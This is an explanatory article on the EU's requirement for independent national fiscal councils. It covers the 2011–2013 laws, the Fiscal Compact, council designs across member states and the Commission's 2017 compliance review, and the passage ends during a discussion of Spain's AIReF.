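# EU-mandated national fiscal councils and the European Fiscal Board

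## What fiscal councils are and why the EU wanted one in every country

A fiscal council is a public body, independent of the government, that assesses the government's economic forecasts, budgets and compliance with fiscal rules (legal limits on deficits, debt or spending). EU documents call it an independent fiscal institution, or IFI. Between 2011 and 2013, EU law made this independent monitoring compulsory, mainly for countries that use the euro. In *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU*, the European Commission (2025) counted 31 councils in the EU and expected a Polish one to start work in January 2026. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) lists 54 councils worldwide at the end of 2024, about half of them in EU member states.

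A fiscal council publishes judgements but sets no tax rates and approves no spending. The finance ministry drafts the budget and usually the forecast behind it, and the council checks that work from outside. A central bank is also independent of ministers, but it makes its own decisions, above all on interest rates, whereas IMF staff described fiscal councils in 2013 as "only facilitators" of sound public finances. National audit offices are more similar to fiscal councils, but they traditionally examine accounts after the money has been spent, while a council concentrates much of its effort on plans and projections. The distinction is not sharp, since Finland, France and Lithuania attach their councils to the national court of auditors.

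Jankovics and Sherwood (2017), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the EU Member States*, explain why a country might want a separate council when auditors, central banks and universities already comment on budgets. They argue that a council can pool expertise in one place and obtain confidential data that outsiders cannot, and that watchdog tasks lose force when scattered over many institutions. They distinguish fiscal councils from "independent fiscal authorities", in which unelected experts would set the annual deficit target or even adjust taxes. Economists have proposed such authorities several times. In the EU, only Hungary comes near to having one, because its council can block the final vote on a budget that breaks the national debt rule.

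### Deficit bias and optimism bias

Fiscal policy has a deficit bias when governments persistently borrow more than any sensible plan would call for. As evidence of this bias, Calmfors and Wren-Lewis (2011), in *What should fiscal councils do?*, point to gross government debt in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, which rose from around 40% of GDP in the mid-1970s to about 75% in the mid-1990s. They see no series of bad shocks that could justify such a long rise.

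Their benchmark for a sensible plan is tax smoothing. Suppose the harm done by taxes grows with the square of the tax level, so that one year of very high taxes hurts more than several years of moderate ones. Write T for the tax level, r for the real interest rate and β for the weight a government gives to next year's costs relative to this year's. The least harmful way to carry an inherited debt then satisfies

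T(this year) = β(1 + r) × T(next year).

If β(1 + r) equals 1, taxes stay level and just cover the interest, so the debt stays constant, whatever its size. A government that may lose the next election gives the future less weight, so its β is lower. With r at 3% and β at 0.95, β(1 + r) is about 0.98, so each year's taxes are about 2% lower than the next year's and the debt keeps growing.

The benchmark is awkward for fiscal rules. After a deep recession it is best to let debt rise and bring it down slowly, which a fixed annual ceiling does not allow. A rule with enough exceptions to permit it becomes too complicated for voters to check. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis see a use for a council here, either to monitor the complicated rule or to judge when a departure from the simple one is justified. The same uncertainty leads them to oppose handing over the decision itself. Economists do not agree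 on the right level of debt, and without agreement on the goal the choice should stay with elected politicians. (Calmfors was on the Swedish fiscal council at the time, so this is partly a practitioner's view of the job.)

Impatience is only one of six explanations of deficit bias that Calmfors and Wren-Lewis collect, and a body without power could do more about some than about others. If voters do not know the true state of the budget, or believe that a tax cut will pay for itself, publishing the arithmetic addresses the cause directly. Publication may also help with the common-pool problem, in which each spending minister or lobby presses for its own project and ignores the total cost, because the finance minister can cite the council against colleagues. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis consider the evidence for the common-pool explanation strong. Publication seems much less useful if today's voters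 knowingly leave the debt to people not yet born, or if a government borrows on purpose to constrain its successor, because nobody is misinformed in those cases.

Optimism bias is the tendency of official forecasts to overstate growth, and with it future tax revenue. Jonung and Larch (2004), in *Improving fiscal policy in the EU*, studied the growth forecasts behind the budgets of Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom from 1987 to 2003. Italian forecasts overstated growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year on average, and German ones by about half a point. French forecasts overstated it by less, and the British Treasury's showed no significant bias.

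Optimistic growth forecasts widen deficits because governments base their spending plans on them. When growth falls short, so does revenue, but the spending commitments remain. If spending is 45% of GDP, growth half a point below forecast opens a gap of a little over 0.2% of GDP with no change in policy. Jonung and Larch put the yearly effect at 0.2 to 0.3% of GDP in Germany and Italy, enough to add about one percentage point to each country's debt ratio over the first five years of the euro. These amounts are modest, but they add up when the errors always go in the same direction. They suggest that governments favour optimistic forecasts because these let them put off tax rises or spending cuts and blame bad luck afterwards.

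Jonung and Larch's evidence that biased forecasts lead to deficits is weaker than their evidence of the bias itself. They had 18 observations per country, and the Italian result took the expected sign only after they made a special allowance for the early 1990s. A discussant in Economic Policy's *Improving fiscal policy in the EU* (2013) found the paper persuasive on the bias but less so on its effect, asked why it covered so few countries, and thought the Commission's forecasts were clearly better than the government's only for Germany. Jonung and Larch also cite a separate study that found the bias in Germany, Italy, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and Sweden. Larch, Malzubris and Busse later reported in *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes* that some governments had used optimistic medium-term growth forecasts to postpone adjustment or justify looser budgets.

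### Why one state's debt concerns the others

A neighbouring country wouldn't have much standing to complain about any of this if each state had its own currency, but monetary union changed that. Jonung and Larch call the arrangement historically unique because independent states gave up control of their money but kept the right to tax and spend.

While the euro was still being planned, the Committee for the Study of Economic and Monetary Union (1989), chaired by Jacques Delors, observed in its *Report on economic and monetary union in the European Community* that large and persistent deficits in certain countries were already placing a disproportionate burden on monetary policy. Once exchange rates were permanently fixed, a country would no longer be able to devalue its currency to correct an imbalance. The committee wanted most economic decisions to stay national, but within binding limits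 on the size and financing of deficits.

*Fiscal Policy in Europe* (1989) explained that, with fixed exchange rates and a common interest rate, a spending boom in one member country raises prices in all of them, and the others bear part of the financial cost as that country's balance of payments worsens. Kincaid and Watson, in *Avoiding another crisis*, recall another concern, that governments and their lenders would count on a bailout and so borrow and lend too freely. To guard against these risks, the treaties banned central banks from financing deficits and established that no member has to pay another's debts, and the Stability and Growth Pact set limits on deficits and debt.

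### The rules in plain words

The EU adopted the Stability and Growth Pact in 1997, and it has applied in full since 1999. Its two reference values are a deficit of 3% of GDP and a debt of 60%. A state with debt above 60% must reduce it at a satisfactory pace. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis found breaches in 44 of 177 possible cases before the financial crisis, even with a generous reading of the debt rule.

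The raw deficit is a poor guide to policy because it grows in every recession, so the Pact came to rely on the structural balance. *EU requirements for national budgetary frameworks* (European Court of Auditors, 2019) defines this as the actual balance without the effects of the business cycle and of one-off or temporary measures. If a country has a deficit of 4% of GDP in a slump, and two points come from lost revenue and extra unemployment benefit and half a point from a bank rescue, its structural deficit is 1.5%. Each government had to move towards a medium-term objective, a target for the structural balance close to zero. The Pact allowed euro-area states a structural deficit of at most 1% of GDP. The Fiscal Compact, part of a separate treaty signed in 2012, tightened this limit to 0.5% except for states with low debt and low risks.

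Nobody can observe the structural balance directly, which is its weakness. Calculating it requires an estimate of potential output, what the economy could produce without a boom or a slump, and economists usually derive that estimate from growth figures that include forecasts. Overly optimistic growth forecasts therefore also make the structural balance look healthier, so the indicator meant to discipline a government can hide the bias that Jonung and Larch measured.

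Since the 2024 reform, the main measure has been the net expenditure path, a ceiling on the yearly growth of government spending over a plan of four or five years. According to the Council of the European Union (2025), in *Specifications on the Implementation of the Stability and Growth Pact*, the calculation excludes interest payments, spending covered by EU funds, national co-financing of EU programmes, the cyclical part of unemployment benefits, and one-offs. It also subtracts the revenue from new tax and other revenue measures. A government can therefore spend the proceeds of a new tax and stay on its path, but a windfall from a boom does not allow it to spend more. Spending is far easier to observe than a structural balance, but forecasts still matter because the ceilings are based on long-run debt projections. Bouabdallah, Checherita-Westphal and colleagues (2025), in *Medium-term fiscal-structural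 plans under the revised Stability and Growth Pact*, point out how sensitive the new framework is to its assumptions.

### Regulations, directives and treaties

The duty to have independent monitoring rests on different kinds of EU legal acts, which leave governments different amounts of freedom. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, so it needs no national law to take effect. A directive binds a state only as to the result, and the national authorities choose the form and methods when they write its requirements into their own law (transposition).

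The Fiscal Compact is an intergovernmental treaty, an agreement between states under international law that binds only those that join it. *The United Kingdom and the Fiscal Compact* explains that it stood formally outside the EU treaties while covering much of the same ground as EU legislation. Its position outside the treaties limited its enforcement. According to the European Court of Auditors, the EU's Court of Justice could rule on whether a state had transposed the Compact into national law, but the EU institutions could not make the state apply that law.

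### From a national habit to a European demand

Some countries had fiscal councils long before the EU required them. The Commission says there were "only a handful" before the new legislation, and names the Central Planning Bureau (CPB) in the Netherlands, the Danish Economic Councils, the Federal Planning Bureau in Belgium and the research institute WIFO in Austria. Most of these have wider tasks than a typical council. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis add newer bodies in Sweden, Hungary, Slovenia and the United Kingdom, which brings the total to at least eight of the 27 countries then in the EU.

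Jonung and Larch drew their best argument from the older institutions. The Netherlands, Belgium and Austria already left the official growth forecast to an independent agency, and none of the agencies' forecasts showed a statistically significant bias. Jonung and Larch proposed that every member state do the same, with a law forbidding the finance ministry to use any other figures. They even considered having an international organisation make the forecasts, to limit the influence of domestic politicians.

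Three agencies are weak evidence for a rule covering the whole EU. Belgium had placed its forecaster under a formal legal obligation, but Austria relied on an informal agreement, so the law can hardly explain why Austrian forecasts were unbiased. Governments that accepted an independent forecaster for decades may already have been less inclined to bias their forecasts. The British Treasury also produced unbiased forecasts in those years without an independent body.

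The debt crisis turned the proposal into a demand. Government debt across the OECD rose from 73% of GDP in 2007 to 97% in 2010. Greece had broken the rules, but Ireland and Spain had stayed within the Pact's limits every year from 1999 to 2007. Their governments had mistaken a boom for a permanent improvement, and their budgets collapsed when it ended. A sceptical review of their growth assumptions might have caught this mistake, which checks on the deficit alone had missed.

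In October 2010 the Task Force to the European Council, in *Strengthening Economic Governance in the EU*, called for a fundamental shift in governance that would still leave countries responsible for their own budgets. Through the Task Force, finance ministers agreed to develop European standards for fiscal councils. That December Ireland accepted a rescue loan from the EU and the IMF and, as part of the terms, committed to setting up an advisory council. National councils suited the politics of the time because member states had kept sovereignty over their budgets, and the Commission believed that countries would stick to European goals only if they built them into their own budget-making.

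An outside mandate can evidently create fiscal councils, since their number has grown from a handful to more than thirty. But the Dutch and Danish institutions developed in their own countries, where they had time to earn a reputation and governments were used to hearing unwelcome figures. How much of that reputation and acceptance can an outside legal duty create? The same question will arise for national bodies that monitor how much influence people keep as AI systems take over more of their work.

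## The laws of 2011 to 2013 that made independent monitoring a duty

European governments took on the duty of independent monitoring in four steps over eighteen months: a directive in November 2011, a treaty in March 2012, a set of common principles in June 2012 and a regulation in May 2013. The later texts describe the monitoring body in much more detail than the first. But the negotiators dropped several requirements, which helps explain why today's councils differ so much.

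### The Directive of 2011

The first of these laws was part of the Six-Pack, six EU laws on economic governance that followed the debt crisis. *Council Directive 2011/85/EU* (2011) required member states to adopt their own numerical fiscal rules, such as a limit on the deficit. The United Kingdom, then a member, was exempt from this part of the directive. Under Article 6, each rule needs a defined target, consequences for a breach, and effective and timely monitoring. The monitoring must be based on "reliable and independent analysis" by independent bodies or by bodies with functional autonomy, which may sit inside a larger institution but do this task without instructions from the fiscal authorities.

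A government could read this as a duty to obtain independent analysis, but not to set up an institution. The Directive has no provisions on a monitoring body's members, funding or right to information. According to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission drafted the Directive in three months and regarded its contents as minimum requirements, because it thought best practice would not fit the member states' very different administrations.

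The Directive also took a first step against optimistic forecasts. Article 4 requires governments to base their plans on the most likely economic scenario or a more prudent one, compare their forecast with the Commission's, and explain any significant difference. If a later evaluation finds a significant bias in the macroeconomic forecasts over at least four consecutive years, the government must take action and make it public. The test is slow because four budgets will already have relied on the biased figures. The Directive also let the finance ministry keep making the forecast itself and did not specify who should do the evaluation.

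### The Fiscal Compact and the seven principles

On 2 March 2012, twenty-five states signed the treaty that contains the Fiscal Compact. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission presented under Article 8 of the Treaty* (2017) reproduces the relevant articles. Article 3(1) limits the structural deficit and requires a correction mechanism that starts automatically after a significant deviation. Article 3(2) gave the parties one year from the treaty's entry into force to put these rules into national law through provisions "of binding force and permanent character, preferably constitutional".

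Article 3(2) mentions independent monitoring only briefly. States must base their correction mechanisms on common principles proposed by the Commission, which cover, among other subjects, the "role and independence" of the national institutions that monitor compliance. The treaty therefore implies that such institutions will exist but leaves their description to another document.

That document was the Commission's *Common principles on national fiscal correction mechanisms* (2012), dated 20 June. Finance ministers endorsed it the next day. Six of its seven principles deal with the correction mechanism, including its legal status, the events that start it, the size and speed of the correction, and escape clauses, which suspend the correction in exceptional circumstances. The seventh covers the monitoring bodies. It calls for national law to provide for public assessments by the body, legal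 safeguards for its independence, and a duty on the government to "comply or explain", meaning to follow the assessments or say publicly why it does not. The Commission argued that comply or explain would stop governments from simply ignoring the assessments but leave them responsible for policy.

The assessments follow the stages of a correction. Suppose a government's medium-term objective is a structural deficit of 0.5% of GDP and it ends the year at 1.5%. The council has to judge publicly whether the conditions for starting the correction mechanism have arisen. Once the government has a plan for getting back to 0.5%, the council assesses whether the correction is following the plan and the national rules. If a severe recession then begins, it assesses whether the circumstances justify using the escape clause and, later, whether they have ended. These escape-clause assessments are close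 to the task Calmfors and Wren-Lewis had in mind for a council.

### How the Regulation took shape

The Commission had proposed the Regulation on 23 November 2011, two weeks after ministers adopted the Directive. Parltrack's *Economic governance*, a record of the law's passage, notes that the Commission carried out no impact assessment. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) was more demanding than the Directive. It would have required each euro-area state to set up an "independent fiscal council", adopt a binding and preferably constitutional rule on the budget balance, and base its budget on an independent body's forecasts.

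National governments loosened this within three months. The Council of the European Union's *Draft regulation of the European parliament and of the council* (2012) replaced the fiscal council with "independent bodies or bodies endowed with functional autonomy" and dropped the preference for a constitutional rule. It also let the finance ministry keep producing the forecast as long as an independent body endorsed it, or formally accepted it as a basis for the budget. The first change was partly one of name, since the Commission had itself defined a fiscal council as a functionally autonomous body. The forecasting change mattered more, because Jonung and Larch had wanted to take the forecast away from the ministry altogether. Endorsement lets the ministry write the first draft and leaves the council to decide whether an error is large enough to justify refusing it.

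The think tank cep also raised a legal objection to the Commission's draft. In *Monitoring of Budget Policy and Strengthening the Deficit Procedure (Regulation)* (2014), it welcomed the independent forecasts but argued that the EU could not use its power to monitor budgets to make states write European budget rules into their own law. According to its preamble, the final Regulation adds no new requirements for national numerical rules. The obligation to adopt a balanced-budget rule stayed in the Fiscal Compact, which states had accepted by treaty.

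The European Parliament moved in the other direction in June 2012, when it adopted its amendments by 501 votes to 138, with 36 abstentions. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) records them. Parliament restored the name "fiscal council" and added an annex of minimum requirements. A council's leaders would serve non-renewable terms, preferably longer than a parliamentary term, and would lose their posts only for serious misconduct. Councils would choose their staff by open competition, have resources in proportion to their mandate and, as a rule, enjoy full legal access to the information they needed. Where a council was part of another institution, its opinions would commit only the council. Parliament also replaced the Commission's claim in the preamble of "strong evidence" that rules-based fiscal frameworks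 are effective with a statement that they "can be important". The final law keeps the milder wording.

Negotiations began in July 2012 and were difficult. Fiscal councils were a small part of the dispute, as Parliament was also pressing for jointly issued euro-area debt. The two sides agreed on 20 February 2013, and the Council of the European Union's *Draft consolidated version of the text* (2013) set out the result. Parliament approved it by 526 votes to 86, with 66 abstentions, and it entered into force on 30 May 2013. A shorter list, in line with the Commission's seventh principle, had replaced Parliament's annex.

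### What the Regulation requires

Article 2 of *Regulation (EU) No 473/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) defines independent bodies as structurally independent or functionally autonomous from the budgetary authorities. National law must guarantee them a high degree of autonomy and accountability, including:

1. a statutory basis in national laws, regulations or binding administrative provisions;
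2. freedom from instructions by the budgetary authorities or any other public or private body;
3. the capacity to communicate publicly in a timely manner;
4. procedures for nominating members on the basis of experience and competence;
5. adequate resources and appropriate access to information for their mandate.

Article 4 requires the draft budget, due by 15 October each year, and the medium-term fiscal plan, due by the end of April, to use macroeconomic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. The government must publish these forecasts with the budget or plan. Article 5 requires states to have independent bodies that monitor compliance with the national fiscal rules, and it repeats the three public assessments from the seventh principle.

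Article 5 requires these assessments only "where appropriate", which weakens the duty. Fasone's *The Constitutional Role of Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Eurozone* treats them as tasks that states may assign to their councils. The European Commission was stricter in its 2017 report, checking whether each state bound by the Fiscal Compact had given its council all three tasks.

These rules do not require a state to create a new institution. The preamble of Regulation 473/2013 allows a government to designate a suitable unit of an existing institution, provided that the unit has specific monitoring tasks and its own statutory regime and meets the other conditions. A state may also divide the work among several bodies if their responsibilities do not overlap, although the preamble discourages this. EUDAIMONIA (2024), a legal research project at the University of Liège, compares the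 design obligations that EU law places on national bodies. Its entry for the Regulation notes that diverse institutional arrangements are accepted and lists no obligation on composition, although Article 2 does require competence and experience.

There was a good argument for this flexibility, since forcing the Netherlands, Belgium and Austria to replace their long-established institutions might have destroyed the kind of reputation the law was meant to build elsewhere. But a government with no such tradition could use the same flexibility to give the job to a small unit in an existing office, and the legal text cannot easily distinguish between the two cases.

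### Who is bound

The Directive covers all member states. By the European Commission's count in 2017, the Fiscal Compact bound 22 of the 25 signatories: the 19 states that then used the euro, plus Bulgaria, Denmark and Romania. Hungary, Poland and Sweden had signed the wider treaty but were not bound by this part of it. Regulation 473/2013 applies only to euro-area states. For example, the Compact requires Denmark to have its balanced-budget rule independently monitored, but Denmark is not subject to the Regulation's rules on forecasts.

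Bulgaria already had a duty under the Fiscal Compact to have independent monitoring when it adopted the euro on 1 January 2026. It had passed a law on a stand-alone fiscal council in April 2015, and the Commission judged that law compliant two years later. Adopting the euro also brought Bulgaria under the Regulation, which Article 1(3) applies to countries that use the currency. Bulgaria now has to base its budgets on independently produced or endorsed macroeconomic forecasts and send a draft budgetary plan to the Commission and the Eurogroup (the euro-area finance ministers) every October. The definition of independence in Article 2 also applies directly in Bulgaria.

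### Courts, fines and rescue loans

Under Article 8 of the Fiscal Compact, the Commission reports on whether each party has put the required provisions into national law. If it finds that one has not, one or more of the others must take the matter to the EU's Court of Justice. Any party can also sue without waiting for the Commission. The Court's judgment is binding. If the losing state does not comply, a second case can lead to a fine of up to 0.1% of its GDP. Euro-area states pay the fine to the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund.

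This threat has two weaknesses. Governments have to sue one another, and they may prefer not to when they need each other's votes on other matters. The Court's power also covers only the written provisions, so a state could pass a compliant law and then underfund its council. The Regulation is stronger because it is ordinary EU law, and the Commission can itself take a state to court for failing to apply it.

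Losing access to rescue funds was probably the more persuasive threat. The preamble of the European Stability Mechanism treaty made new rescue programmes conditional, from 1 March 2013, on ratification of the treaty containing the Fiscal Compact. Once the transposition deadline had passed, a state also had to comply with Article 3(2) to qualify. Few governments could be sure in 2012 that they would never need the fund. Lenders put more direct pressure on countries already in trouble. Besides the Irish programme of 2010, Fasone mentions Greece in 2015 and Spain as cases where a fiscal council was among the conditions for financial assistance.

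Such leverage works best on weak borrowers when they need a loan. It gives a rich country with low borrowing costs little reason to do more than the minimum, and it fades once a crisis is over. A government that creates a council to qualify for a loan may also be less interested in what the council says afterwards.

### What the laws left out

The seven principles had political backing, but the European Court of Auditors notes that a Commission communication is not binding, so their only legal effect was to serve as a basis for the national mechanisms. The Regulation made the features of independence binding for the euro area but left out other parts, such as the requirement for larger corrections after larger deviations and the duty to comply or explain. A euro-area government could therefore satisfy the Regulation without ever answering its council, until the 2024 reform changed the rules.

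The final law also weakened the proposed requirement for budgetary forecasts. A macroeconomic forecast covers growth, inflation and employment, while a budgetary forecast turns these into expected revenue and spending. The Commission had defined independent forecasts as "macroeconomic and/or budgetary". The auditors read this as a proposal to cover both, although "and/or" would have given governments some room to argue. The final law requires independence only for the macroeconomic forecast. For the budgetary forecast, a government only has to indicate whether an independent body produced or endorsed it.

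The omission lets a ministry get around the check by accepting a realistic growth forecast and then assuming that taxes will bring in more than such growth would normally yield. If revenue is 45% of GDP, overestimating it by 1% creates a shortfall of 0.45% of GDP, about twice the shortfall from overstating growth by half a point. Councils and other bodies interviewed by the auditors also stressed this limitation.

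The auditors then compared the law with IMF and OECD standards and found that the law had no requirements on the number and length of board members' terms, staffing policy, how a council's budget is set, or external review of its work. These details determine how independent a council is in practice. A board member who hopes for reappointment has a reason not to annoy the minister who decides on it. A right to "adequate resources" is hard to enforce if the law does not specify who judges what is adequate. Without external review, a parliament has little basis for judging whether a council is careful or timid.

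The OECD had draft principles available in 2012, so lack of knowledge does not explain these gaps. Parliament's annex would have covered terms of office and recruitment, but even it had no procedure for setting the budget and no external review. The auditors conclude that the missing requirements led to very different kinds of councils. In 2016 the Network of EU IFIs, the councils' voluntary association, asked for minimum standards and an effective system to safeguard them.

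### Unelected experts and elected parliaments

Control over taxes and spending is one of the oldest powers of parliaments. The new laws brought an unelected body into the budget process because of a European demand. Fasone, a scholar of comparative public law, sees a danger to democratic decisions if the findings of experts can replace those of the institutions responsible for the budget. The drafters also saw this danger, and the Fiscal Compact requires that correction mechanisms "fully respect the prerogatives of national Parliaments". The European Parliament wanted councils to have clearly defined mandates so that they could not expand at the expense of national parliaments.

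The seriousness of the danger depends on what a council may do. Fasone uses three models from the political scientist Tobias Tesche. A "trustee" makes binding decisions or intervenes directly in the budget. An "agent" works for the government under its control. An "orchestrator" has no power over the budget and tries to influence it by informing parliament, the press and the public. Fasone classes most, if not all, EU councils as orchestrators and thinks the definition in Article 2 of the Regulation rules out agents.

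EU law does not rule out trustees, however, because the Regulation sets minimum requirements and states may give their councils more power. Fasone writes that no member state has done so since the crisis, but Hungary's council, with its veto, is at least a partial exception. The European Commission's 2017 report describes other borderline cases. In Belgium, Bulgaria and France, the correction mechanism starts automatically when the council finds a significant deviation. Greece had announced an amendment that would let the government submit a budget to parliament only if the council had assessed it positively, and the Commission approved the Greek law on condition that this amendment was made. The objection applies directly to such a rule, because experts could use it to keep a budget from reaching elected members.

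Fasone's reply to the objection starts from the position parliaments were already in. The finance ministry has the data, the models and the staff, so members of parliament often have to vote on figures that they cannot check. A council with its own access to information can give them an independent estimate and a list of doubtful assumptions. On this view councils take influence from the executive and pass some of it to parliament. Italian law gives an example of how this can work. If the government and the council differ significantly, one third of the members of the parliamentary finance committee can require the government to comply or explain. An opposition minority may therefore be able to force an answer that it could not have obtained by voting. (Italy later promised to apply the principle even without such a request.)

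I find no conflict between the reply and the objection once the powers of the council are clear.

A council that can only publish its findings takes no decision away from parliament. The fiscal rules limit the deficit, and they would bind parliament with or without a council. The objection is a serious one against automatic triggers and vetoes.

Fasone's argument also requires that the information be reliable and independent of the government, and that the government respond to it. A council inside the executive without real autonomy could make matters worse by giving the ministry's figures undeserved credibility. Fasone expects that councils may need years to become useful to parliaments, and cites research by Michal Horvath in which better-resourced councils were also better placed to support scrutiny. The Regulation provided for adequate resources but set no procedure for securing them,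 and it did not oblige governments to respond, so both conditions depended largely on what each state chose to put in its own law.

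## How governments set up the councils and how the Commission checked them

Governments had little time to set up the councils. They had to transpose the 2011 Directive by 31 December 2013 and the Fiscal Compact by 1 January 2014. A few states already had a suitable institution, but most had to pass a law, agree on members and recruit staff.

### From a dozen states to all 27

Around a dozen member states had a council in 2011, according to the European Commission's *On the capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025), and several of those councils had no settled tasks yet. Portugal adopted the statutes of its Public Finance Council in October 2011, a few weeks before ministers adopted the Directive, and Slovakia created its council by constitutional law that December. Most of the other councils came after the Fiscal Compact. The laws the Commission later examined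 date from late 2012 in Ireland, France and Italy, and from 2013 in Latvia, Germany, Austria and Spain. Estonia, Cyprus, Greece, Luxembourg and Malta legislated in 2014, after the deadline, and Bulgaria and Slovenia in 2015.

Poland was the last member state to set up a council. Neither the Fiscal Compact nor Regulation 473/2013 bound it, and only the 2024 reform extended the main monitoring tasks to every member state. The Polish parliament passed the founding act, *Ustawa z dnia 20 grudnia 2024 r. o Radzie Fiskalnej* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2025), under which the council gives opinions on the macroeconomic forecasts behind the budget. The lower house appointed one of the members only on 21 November 2025 (*W sprawie powołania członka Rady Fiskalnej*, Monitor Polski, 2025), but the council still began operations on schedule on 1 January 2026 (EU IFI Network, 2026). By mid-February it had published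 its *Komunikat z posiedzenia Rady Fiskalnej* (Rada Fiskalna, 2026), in which it urged that measures that raise spending or cut revenue remain exceptional.

That brought the total to 32 institutions in 27 states, since five states have two each. The European Commission counts an institution only if it has at least one of the tasks listed in EU law and meets basic criteria for independence. Austria, Greece and Portugal also have parliamentary budget offices that do similar work, but these are not counted because they perform none of those tasks. Germany is counted as having one institution, although an attached group of forecasters endorses the government's forecast and a separate advisory board monitors the fiscal rule. Every state has therefore assigned the job to at least one institution, but the total is a poor guide to how much monitoring takes place.

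### Stand-alone councils

By 2017, 12 of the 22 states bound by the Fiscal Compact had chosen a stand-alone council, and the other 10 had placed theirs in or beside an existing institution. A stand-alone council has the advantage that the public can see who is responsible for a judgement. The European Commission cites Ireland, Portugal and Spain, which all chose this model, as evidence that a new council can become a strong participant in budget debates fairly quickly under the right conditions.

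A new organisation, however, has no established reputation and has to find its own office, computer systems and staff. The European Commission found that stand-alone councils usually got their money from the state budget or the finance ministry's budget, so the government whose figures they checked also had a say in what they could spend. Slovakia avoided this by funding its council through the central bank.

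Some councils do not fit clearly into one model. Spain's Independent Authority for Fiscal Responsibility (AIReF) has its own legal personality but is administratively linked to the finance ministry. The Commission classed it as stand-alone, whereas the European Court of Auditors listed it as attached to the ministry. The two institutions disagreed in the same way about Luxembourg's National Council of Public Finances.

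### Councils inside a host

A host institution can give a new council expertise, credibility and some protection for its budget. France attached its High Council of Public Finances to the national court of auditors, and six of the council's eleven members hold their seats because they are the court's president, judges of the court or the head of the statistical institute. The council therefore started with members the finance ministry had not chosen. But it has little control over its own money. When the Commission asked the councils about their 2024 budgets, the French council could not give a figure because its funding came out of the court's general budget.

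Estonia put its council inside the central bank. According to the fact sheets in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the bank approves the council's budget, which must be large enough for it to do its job independently, and separately pays the wages of the three economists who support it. The council considered its funding for 2024 comfortable. The finance ministry has no direct way to put financial pressure on the council, although the bank could ask the government to reimburse some costs and has so far chosen not to. The council instead depends heavily on the bank. A department head at the bank, not the council's chair, decides whom to hire, and the bank's supervisory board appoints and can dismiss the council's members on the governor's proposal.

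Italy's Parliamentary Budget Office works alongside parliament, and the two chambers fund it equally. This suits its purpose of helping members of parliament question the government. But the parliamentary majority usually supports the government and might prefer an uncritical office. Italian law reduces this risk by having the budget committees shortlist ten candidates by a two-thirds majority, which normally requires some agreement with the opposition.

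Readers may also not realise that a report from a council hosted by an audit office or a central bank comes from the country's fiscal watchdog, and the European Commission warns that this can complicate communication with the public. A hosted council depends heavily on its host's reputation and on whether the host interferes with its work, and a founding law cannot fully control either.

### Two institutions for one job

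Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Slovenia each already had an institution with a long record of economic forecasting. Each country let that institution keep producing the forecast used for the budget and had another body monitor the fiscal rules.

| State | Produces the macroeconomic forecast | Monitors the fiscal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Institute of Economic Research (WIFO) | Fiscal Advisory Council |
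| Belgium | Federal Planning Bureau | A section of the High Council of Finance |
| Luxembourg | National statistics institute (STATEC) | National Council of Public Finances |
| Netherlands | Central Planning Bureau (CPB) | Advisory Division of the Council of State |
| Slovenia | Institute of Macroeconomic Analysis and Development | Fiscal Council |

The division preserves the old forecasters' reputation and also lets one institution check the other. WIFO cannot independently evaluate its own forecasts, so Austria's Fiscal Advisory Council does. In its latest evaluation, covering 2005 to 2023, the council found no systematic bias in the forecasts of either WIFO or the finance ministry.

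The drawback is again low visibility, because no single institution stands out as the national watchdog. The preamble of the 2024 directive warns against "excessive institutional fragmentation" for this reason. An existing forecaster can also retain its old ties to the executive. The European Court of Auditors listed the Dutch CPB as attached to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Luxembourg's STATEC as attached to the Ministry of the Economy. EU law accepts such ties if the institution has functional autonomy, and the CPB's long record suggests that this can work.

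A state can combine the models. Austria's monitoring council, for example, has its office at the central bank, and the Dutch one is a division of the government's highest advisory body. A council's model is therefore less informative than practical details such as who hires its economists and who can cut its budget.

### The Commission's review of the Fiscal Compact

On 22 February 2017, more than three years after the deadline, the Commission published its review of how the 22 parties had put the Fiscal Compact into national law. It had sent finance ministries a questionnaire in 2014, asked for clarifications in July 2015, and opened a formal consultation on the remaining problems in May 2016. For each country it examined the legal status of the new provisions, the wording of the balanced-budget rule, the correction mechanism, and the role and independence of the monitoring body.

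The Commission found only six countries compliant without qualification: Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland and Malta. It declared another 14 compliant in light of promises, clarifications or pending amendments. Austria, for instance, had no law obliging the government to comply or explain, but promised to follow the principle. Belgium still had to amend its law to secure the functional autonomy of its monitoring body. The remaining two, Spain and Slovenia, would be compliant only "if and when" they acted.

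This wording spared the other governments having to sue. The Commission found no country in breach, not even Slovenia, which had no functioning council at the time. The legal scholars Fromage and Dermine (2017) called the assessment "rather generous and prudent" in *The fiscal compact and its implementation in member states*.

The European Central Bank was blunter, describing the transposition in *The fiscal compact* (ECB, 2017) as slow, incomplete and disappointing. It pointed out that a government's promise is not legally enforceable, and found that ten countries, including France, Italy and Spain, had not yet written an unconditional duty to comply or explain into their legal frameworks.

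The Commission's treatment of weak legal provisions is also questionable. In Cyprus, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Romania, the law that implemented the Fiscal Compact had the same rank as a budget law, so a later budget might depart from it, and it was often unclear whether a court could intervene. The Commission accepted these arrangements partly because a strong monitoring body could make up for the weakness. Yet the ECB named Denmark, France and the Netherlands among the countries whose national law did not fully ensure the council's independence, so in those three cases the safeguard the Commission relied on was itself imperfect.

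The Commission's approach still had some merit, because a conditional verdict gave a government a specific defect to repair. Spain and Slovenia had the strictest conditions, so they are the best test of whether this worked.

### Spain's restricted access to information

The law that created AIReF in November 2013 gave it broad access to economic and financial information, but the rules for applying the law were narrower. The council's 2014 statute prevented it from requesting auxiliary or supporting material, and a ministerial order of June 2015 set further limits. Supporting material can include the calculations behind a revenue estimate, where a council would look for errors.

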